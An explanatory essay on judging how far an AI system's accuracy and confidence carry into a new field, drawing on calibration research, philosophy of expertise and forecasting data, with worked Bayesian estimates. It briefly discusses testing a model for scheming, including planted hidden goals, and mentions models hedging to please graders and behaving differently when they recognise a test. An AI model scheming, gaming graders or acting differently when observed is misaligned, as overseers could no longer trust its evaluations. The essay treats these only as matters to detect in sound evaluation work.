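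Very small models can score very well on this measure. LFM3-1.7B has a guess rate of 8%, and MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. A model can get a low guess rate by declining almost every question, but it is then about as unhelpful as an adviser who answers every question with "50%".

Restraint can change quickly from one generation to the next. Gemini 3 Pro led the test soon after its launch in 2025 with a net score of 13, which The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes mainly to its accuracy. Its guess rate was 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*. A year later, Google's models had the lowest guess rate of any leading developer's, at 4%. Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy, so the two figures don't come from quite the same test, but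 that is unlikely to explain such a large fall. Buyers should therefore retest a model's restraint with each release, as they should its accuracy.

### Training a model to know its limits

Developers can reward calibration directly. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer along with its probability q of being right, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

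reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. A model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.30 on average by claiming certainty and 0.21 by saying 70%, so honesty pays.

Damani and colleagues found that training with the Brier penalty improved calibration both on the kinds of question used in training and on other kinds, without reducing accuracy. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with its reward of 1 or 0, tended to make calibration worse. The Brier result is more encouraging than the petroleum engineers' results, but the unfamiliar subjects were still sets of questions with known answers, and the model was small by the standards of 2026.

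An earlier study by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), had more mixed results. The researchers trained models to predict whether they would be able to answer a question. On new kinds of task, the models could still partly tell which questions they would get right, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. This resembles the results for human experts on the "irrelevant" test questions, where the ranking also carried over better than the probabilities.

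### Testing the confidence behind the 2%

An estimate of 2% that the next model is scheming expresses 98% confidence that it is not. The company has no outcomes to score the estimate against, but it can test whether the system's confidence changes with how much evidence the system has.

The company could adapt the invented-terms test by giving the system a file on a model that doesn't exist, or a real file with the evidence removed but the format kept, and asking for the same estimate. If the system declines, or says that it is only repeating a general rate, it has detected that something is missing. If it answers 2% again, the original estimate probably depended little on the evidence.

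Models with planted goals allow a more exact test. The company could ask the system which models have a hidden goal and how sure it is, first with goals planted by a familiar method and then with goals planted by a method it has never seen. If its accuracy falls from 90% to 60% while its average confidence falls from 92% to 86%, its sensitivity on Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's measure is 6 ÷ 30 = 0.20, which is lower than the average for people with no training.

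It is harder to score well on this measure just by sounding humble. A model that has learned that graders like caution might hedge every answer. This would lower its average confidence and make it seem more modest, but its sensitivity would stay near zero because it would hedge just as much on the cases it could judge well.

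## Deciding how much trust to carry into a new field

People who consult an adviser usually can't judge the answer directly. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He describes five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by other experts (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. All five have equivalents for AI systems, but some are weaker evidence in that case.

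### Arguments, credentials and interests

Much of an expert's argument consists of claims a layperson can't check, which Goldman calls esoteric. The layperson can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise, but warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. The same caution applies to language models, which write fluently whether or not they know the subject well. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that a model's visible reasoning makes people see it as a superior authority and defer to it. So a company shouldn't be much reassured when its system defends the 2% well.

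A degree or licence shows that other experts were satisfied with someone's knowledge. Benchmark scores and outside evaluations give similar evidence about AI systems, and like a licence they cover only what the examiners tested.

Interests are often easier for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A company that wants to release its next model has an interest in a low estimate of scheming. If it also chose how to train and question the system that gives the estimate, that interest could affect the answer without anyone lying. The system would also have a bias of its own if it were reward-seeking.

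### When agreement adds nothing

Goldman uses Bayes' theorem to work out how much a second expert's agreement is worth. For each expert, take the chance that they would hold a view if it were true and divide it by the chance that they would hold it if it were false. The combined strength of two experts, X and Y, is

X's ratio × Y's ratio, given that X already holds the view.

Suppose a layperson starts out 50% confident in a view, and each of two experts would hold it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false. Each expert's ratio is 80/20, or 4. The table shows what happens when both experts hold the view.

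| How Y reached the view | Y's ratio | Combined ratio | Chance that the view is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of X | 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 | 16 | 94% |
| By listening to X and checking some of the reasons | 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 | 6 | 86% |
| By copying X | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 4 | 80% |

The chance is also 80% with X alone, so a follower who copies X adds no evidence, and neither do a thousand such followers. Even if Y agreed with X only 40% of the time, the ratio would still be 1 as long as that rate was the same whether or not X was right.

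Copies of one AI model belong near the last row. Models from different developers are harder to place, because they may have learned the same mistake from the same text. Their agreement is evidence only to the extent that one model would have detected another's mistake.

### Why a track record is the best evidence

Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best source of evidence. The other four sources he lists are signs that someone is probably good at answering, whereas a track record shows how often they were right. But it seems only an expert could tell whether answers in the field were right.

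Goldman's solution is that a claim only experts can judge at one time may be easy for anyone to check at another. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can check by looking up. Similarly, a car owner who can't fix an engine can tell whether it runs after a mechanic repairs it. An expert's success is unlikely to be a lucky guess if there were thousands of possible answers, as there are when a doctor chooses a medicine.

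Track records are hard to use mainly because people seldom have them. A juror can't look up how often each expert witness has been right. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman about whether laypeople can settle disputes between experts by assessing the experts' reliability. Some claims, such as the one about scheming, may become easy to check only when it is too late.

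### Signs that predict accuracy

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, measured how well various signs predict a forecaster's accuracy, using data on 515 people who had worked alone in the Good Judgment Project. They split each person's questions at random into two sets and correlated signs from one set with accuracy on the other. Signs such as education didn't depend on the questions. The table gives the strength of each correlation, ignoring its direction.

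| Sign | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other set of questions | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd's combined forecast | 0.60 |
| Changing forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Changing forecasts often | 0.32 |
| Score on reasoning tests | 0.27 |
| Score on a political knowledge test | 0.10 |
| Having an advanced degree | 0.01 |
| Rating oneself as an expert | 0.00 |

Past accuracy was the best sign of who would forecast well, as Goldman would expect, and people's opinions of their own expertise were worthless. The result for degrees doesn't mean that education is useless. Atanasov and Himmelstein point out that a tournament open only to people with an IQ above 140 would probably find little connection between IQ and accuracy. Similarly, if nearly everyone in a group is well educated, degrees can't explain much of why some forecast better than others.

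These figures come from sets of questions that covered the same mix of subjects. The closest evidence on a change of subject is Tetlock's data on political experts. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that experts' results inside and outside their specialties correlated at 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination. If scores were equally spread in both, experts who beat the average by 10 points inside their specialty would, on average, beat it by only 3 or 4 points outside.

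The drop from 0.74 to between 0.3 and 0.4 suggests a sensible default for human forecasters, which is to keep some of the trust they earned in their old field, but less than half. The drop is only a rough measure of the effect of changing subjects, because the two studies used different scores and different numbers of questions.

### Experts who trespass

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) examines experts who pass judgment in fields where they lack competence. One example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer and a cure for colds. Medical researchers tested the claims and found that the vitamin did not have those effects.

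According to Ballantyne, an expert needs enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Many questions call for evidence or skills from several fields, so people can trespass into another field without noticing. For example, explaining the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Estimating whether a model is scheming probably also draws on several fields, including machine learning, experimental design and forecasting.

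Ballantyne argues that experts who know they are trespassing on another field should become less confident unless they have a good defence. One defence is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as most people would say of astrology. Another is that evidence from the experts' own field settles the matter, but if it did, it would be odd for the debate to continue. A third is that their skills transfer, which he expects to be among the most common defences.

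Ballantyne's reply to that last defence, which applies directly to AI systems, is that even slight changes in a task can stop a skill from transferring, so a good record in one field can't show that the skill has transferred to another. If a classical pianist claims to play jazz as well as Oscar Peterson without having studied it, we can test the claim by asking to hear some jazz. An expert entering a new field also needs background knowledge to use general habits such as looking for other explanations.

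Unlike Pauling, a language model has processed a great deal of text about medicine as well as chemistry, so it may have the new field's evidence. It still needs the skill to weigh that evidence, and the only way to find out whether it has that skill is by checking its answers in the new field.

Some philosophers think Ballantyne is too strict. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. They add that a justified trespasser must know how to defer and to whom. *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* (2021) calls for an account that also covers people who don't admit to trespassing. Such an account would suit AI systems better, since a model may give no sign that a question is outside the fields where it is reliable.

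Ballantyne recommends that people who venture outside their field work with experts from the other one. If a colleague from that field tests an answer and finds it sound, the outsider has better reason to believe it. A company that uses an AI system for legal work can follow this advice by hiring a lawyer to check the system's answers. The advice is less useful for questions about scheming, because no human has a long record of scored answers to those either.

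### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority if its superior knowledge gives people a reason to defer to it. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that AI systems can be authorities in a functional sense, because the gap in knowledge between system and user resembles the one between expert and layperson. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), Lange agrees that some systems probably qualify. On this view, a system needs a superior position and demonstrated reliability, but it doesn't need beliefs.

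Others think this leaves out something essential. According to *New Publication*, a notice from IBME, a biomedical ethics institute in Zurich, Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini argue that AI systems can't be experts and can have at most weak authority in certain contexts. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that language models can't be authorities because nobody can hold them accountable. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the comparison with human experts. They say the comparison was meant to show only that an AI system could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert.

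This dispute matters for deciding who should answer for a mistake, but less for deciding about the 2%. Lange uses a definition that makes authority relative to a person, a field and a time. So a philosopher can accept that the company's system is an authority on proofs without accepting that it is one on scheming.

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that scientists can be justified in trusting deep-learning models (neural networks with many layers), but argues that past accuracy alone can't justify that trust. Models that score equally well in testing can behave very differently in use. Unusual cases may also be more common in the real world than in the test data, and scientists can't look inside a model to see where it will fail.

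His objection is strongest when a system moves to a new field, and weaker when someone tests the system on a random sample of the questions it will face. Such a test measures accuracy even if no one understands how the system works, although a small sample can easily miss rare failures.

### Replacing one's own judgment or adding to it

If a system is more accurate than its user, the user might do best to adopt its answers and ignore their own opinion. Philosophers call this preemption. The argument for it is that mixing in a less reliable opinion can only reduce accuracy. Lange prefers a total evidence view, in which the user weighs the system's answer as one strong reason among others.

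In a hypothetical case, a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, its user does so 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The system's odds of being right are 9 to 1, and the user's are 1.5 to 1.

- If they agree, the odds that they are right are 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 to 1, or 93%.
- If they disagree, the odds that the system is right are 9 ÷ 1.5 = 6 to 1, or 86%.

Preemption correctly has the user side with the system whether or not they agree. But it also sets the user's confidence at 90% in both cases, even though a disagreement is a useful warning that the system may be wrong. The user's own judgment matters more where the system is less reliable. In a new field where the system is right only 60% of the time, for example, it is as likely to be wrong as right when the user disagrees with it.

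Lange turns the view into a rule. Users should defer by default to a system with an established advantage, but withhold or reconsider their trust in any of these situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

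Some experimental evidence supports scrutinizing AI recommendations. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* cites a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations uncritically made worse decisions than those who engaged with the reasoning.

Lange's first condition rules out deferring to the 2%, since nobody has validated the system on such questions. The rule is hard to apply in less extreme cases because it doesn't define where a validated field ends. It also treats trust as all or nothing, when a buyer may want to know how accurate to expect the system to be.

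### A worked estimate for a ninth field

In this invented example, a company has tested an AI system on 500 questions in each of eight fields, and the system answered 96%, 94%, 91%, 90%, 88%, 85%, 81% and 79% correctly. The company wants to use the system in a ninth field.

The average score is 704 ÷ 8 = 88%. The scores differ from the average by 8, 6, 3, 2, 0, −3, −7 and −9 points, and the squares of these differences add up to 252. The between-field spread, measured as a standard deviation, is √(252 ÷ 7) = 6 points.

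If the ninth field is like the other eight, a rough 95% range for the system's accuracy there is

88 ± 2.365 × 6 × √(1 + 1/8) = 88 ± 15.

The 2.365 is the standard multiplier for a 95% range when the spread is estimated from only eight values, and the square root allows for uncertainty about the average. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the range runs from 73% to 100%. A system that is wrong 12% of the time on average could easily be wrong 25% of the time in the new field.

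More questions in the old fields would barely help. With 500 questions per field, chance moves each field's score by about 1.5 points, so nearly all of the 6-point spread reflects real differences between fields. Even with unlimited questions, the bottom of the range would rise by less than half a point. Testing more fields would help slightly more. If the company had scored 30 fields and found the same average and spread, the range would start at about 76%.

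The company can do much better by checking some answers in the ninth field. It can combine them with the old record using a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a proportion. Beta(*a*, *b*) is roughly like having already seen *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones, and its average is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). Beta(22, 3) fits the old record because its average is 22 ÷ 25 = 88% and its standard deviation is 6.4 points, the same as 6 × √(1 + 1/8).

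The company then checks 20 cases in the new field, and the system gets 14 right and 6 wrong. These counts are simply added:

Beta(22 + 14, 3 + 6) = Beta(36, 9), with an average of 36 ÷ 45 = 80%.

The new 95% range is about 67% to 90%. The 4,000 scored answers in the old record came from only eight fields, and those fields differed. The old record therefore counted for no more than 25 answers in the new field, and the 20 fresh cases counted for almost as much.

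### What breaks the estimate

The calculation assumes that the ninth field and the other eight were drawn at random from the same pool. That assumption fails if the company chose the eight because their answers could be checked. Developers can train a system directly in fields where a program can check the answer, so the system will tend to be better there. The 6-point spread measures how much checkable fields differ from one another, not how much they differ as a group from fields whose answers nobody can check.

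The 20 fresh cases offer a partial test of the assumption. If the ninth field really resembled the others, the system would get 14 or fewer right only about 7% of the time. That is a mild warning that the old record may be a poor guide. The company can see how much depends on it by giving it less weight:

| Weight given to the old record | Starting point | After 14 right out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
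| Full | Beta(22, 3), average 88% | 36 ÷ 45 = 80% |
| Half | Beta(11, 1.5), average 88% | 25 ÷ 32.5 = 77% |
| None | Beta(1, 1), average 50% | 15 ÷ 22 = 68% |

The choice of weight changes the answer by up to 12 percentage points. If the company checked 100 cases and 70 were right, the top and bottom rows would give 74% and 70%, so the weight would hardly matter.

Fresh cases can have the same fault as the old fields. If people can check answers only to the easier questions in the ninth field, the 20 cases will make the system look better than it is on the harder ones. For scheming, the company has no naturally occurring cases with known answers, so it would have only the assumptions in the first column and nothing to update them with.

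### Evidence to gather before relying on a system

Of the three practical ways to get evidence from a new field, the cheapest is often a small sample of questions that a specialist can answer. The buyer should draw the sample at random from the questions the system will face. The specialist should answer before seeing the system's answers, because a plausible answer can influence the specialist's judgment.

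Where the answers will arrive later, the company can record the system's predictions now and score them as the outcomes come in, as in Goldman's eclipse example. Until then, it may be able to judge the system by how close its predictions are to a crowd's combined forecast, since that closeness predicted human accuracy fairly well (0.60). This would work badly where the whole crowd could share a mistake.

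If outcomes never become visible, the company can plant cases with known answers, as in tests on models deliberately given a hidden goal. An accounting firm could hide invented frauds among ordinary files. These should be hard to recognise as planted, because the system may behave differently if it can identify them. The firm should also include innocent cases so that it can count false alarms.

Results from planted cases also need adjusting for how common real cases are, as in the breast cancer puzzle. Suppose a system flags 90% of fraudulent files and 10% of innocent ones. In a test where half the files are fraudulent, 90% of its flags are correct, but if only 1% of real files are fraudulent, just 8% are. An accountant who expected 90% of the flags on real files to be correct would accuse a lot of innocent people.

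### A guide to the decision

The table puts the steps in the order in which a buyer can use them.

| What to ask | What would answer it | What to do if nothing does |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate is the system in its old fields? | Scored answers, compared with a simple baseline | Treat its reputation as a reason to test it, not to trust it |
| Could it have learned this skill? | Good feedback in training, or text by people who had good feedback | Assume that the old record carries little weight |
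| How much does its accuracy vary between fields? | A separate score for each field, including some it did badly in | Don't use the overall average as a forecast |
| Does its confidence fall when its accuracy does? | Easy and hard questions, and files with the evidence removed | Ignore its stated confidence |
| How accurate is it in the new field? | A random sample, delayed outcomes or planted cases | Use it only where mistakes are cheap |
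| What would a wrong answer cost, and would anyone notice? | A list of the decisions that depend on the answer | Assume that nobody would notice |

The last row decides how much accuracy is enough. Acting on an answer is worthwhile on average if

chance it is right × gain if right > chance it is wrong × loss if wrong.

Relying on answers that are 80% accurate is worthwhile only if the loss from a wrong answer is less than four times the gain from a right one (0.8 ÷ 0.2). At 67%, the bottom of the range in the worked example, the loss must be less than about twice the gain. A cautious buyer would use the lower figure until more cases came in. Drafting a letter that someone will read before sending easily meets this condition, while choosing a drug dose may not.

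One wrong answer to a customer may cost a company very little, but the same answer repeated to 10,000 customers is expensive. Low stakes should therefore mean that the errors cost little in total, someone will notice them, and the company can reverse them.

Even if the 2% estimate were exactly right, it would not settle whether to release the model. By the same calculation, a 98% chance of safety justifies release only if the harm from a scheming model would be less than 49 times the benefit of releasing a safe one (0.98 ÷ 0.02). Many people who worry about scheming expect far greater harm. The company could still use the system's estimates for less risky decisions, such as which of several models its staff should examine first, as long as they examine the others too.

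### Common mistakes

People can misread skill even when they watch the work. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine they were having an ultrasound scan, and showed them a technician who either did the scan correctly or made a mistake and then corrected it. Some technicians had help from an AI system that was always right. Together with earlier data on academic advisers, the results showed that mistakes lowered trust in the human but hardly affected trust in the AI, which is reasonable because the AI had made none. But people in the medical study also judged skill partly by how the work was arranged, rating the technician's expertise higher when the AI monitored the scan automatically than when the technician asked for its help.

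A system's success at correcting people doesn't prove that it could do the whole job. Spotting a badly placed ultrasound probe, for example, is a different task from deciding whether the patient needs a scan. A buyer should evaluate the system on the task it will perform.

Perhaps the easiest mistake is to trust one's own sense of which tasks are alike, since people misjudge this even for tasks they do themselves. Ballantyne describes an experiment in which people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare because they didn't see that the two had the same underlying structure. He also describes the opposite error, in which people treat different kinds of problem as alike. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number, and one explained that he "only had to add".

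Judging which tasks are alike for an AI system is probably even harder, because people learn which skills go together from other people. They wouldn't learn from that experience that a model good at mathematics might get the date of an election wrong, or that training on mathematics could make it worse at following instructions. Before testing a system, a buyer can write down the score they expect on each of ten tasks, then compare these guesses with the actual scores. If the guesses are far off, the buyer's belief that the new field is "basically the same" as an old one shouldn't count for much.
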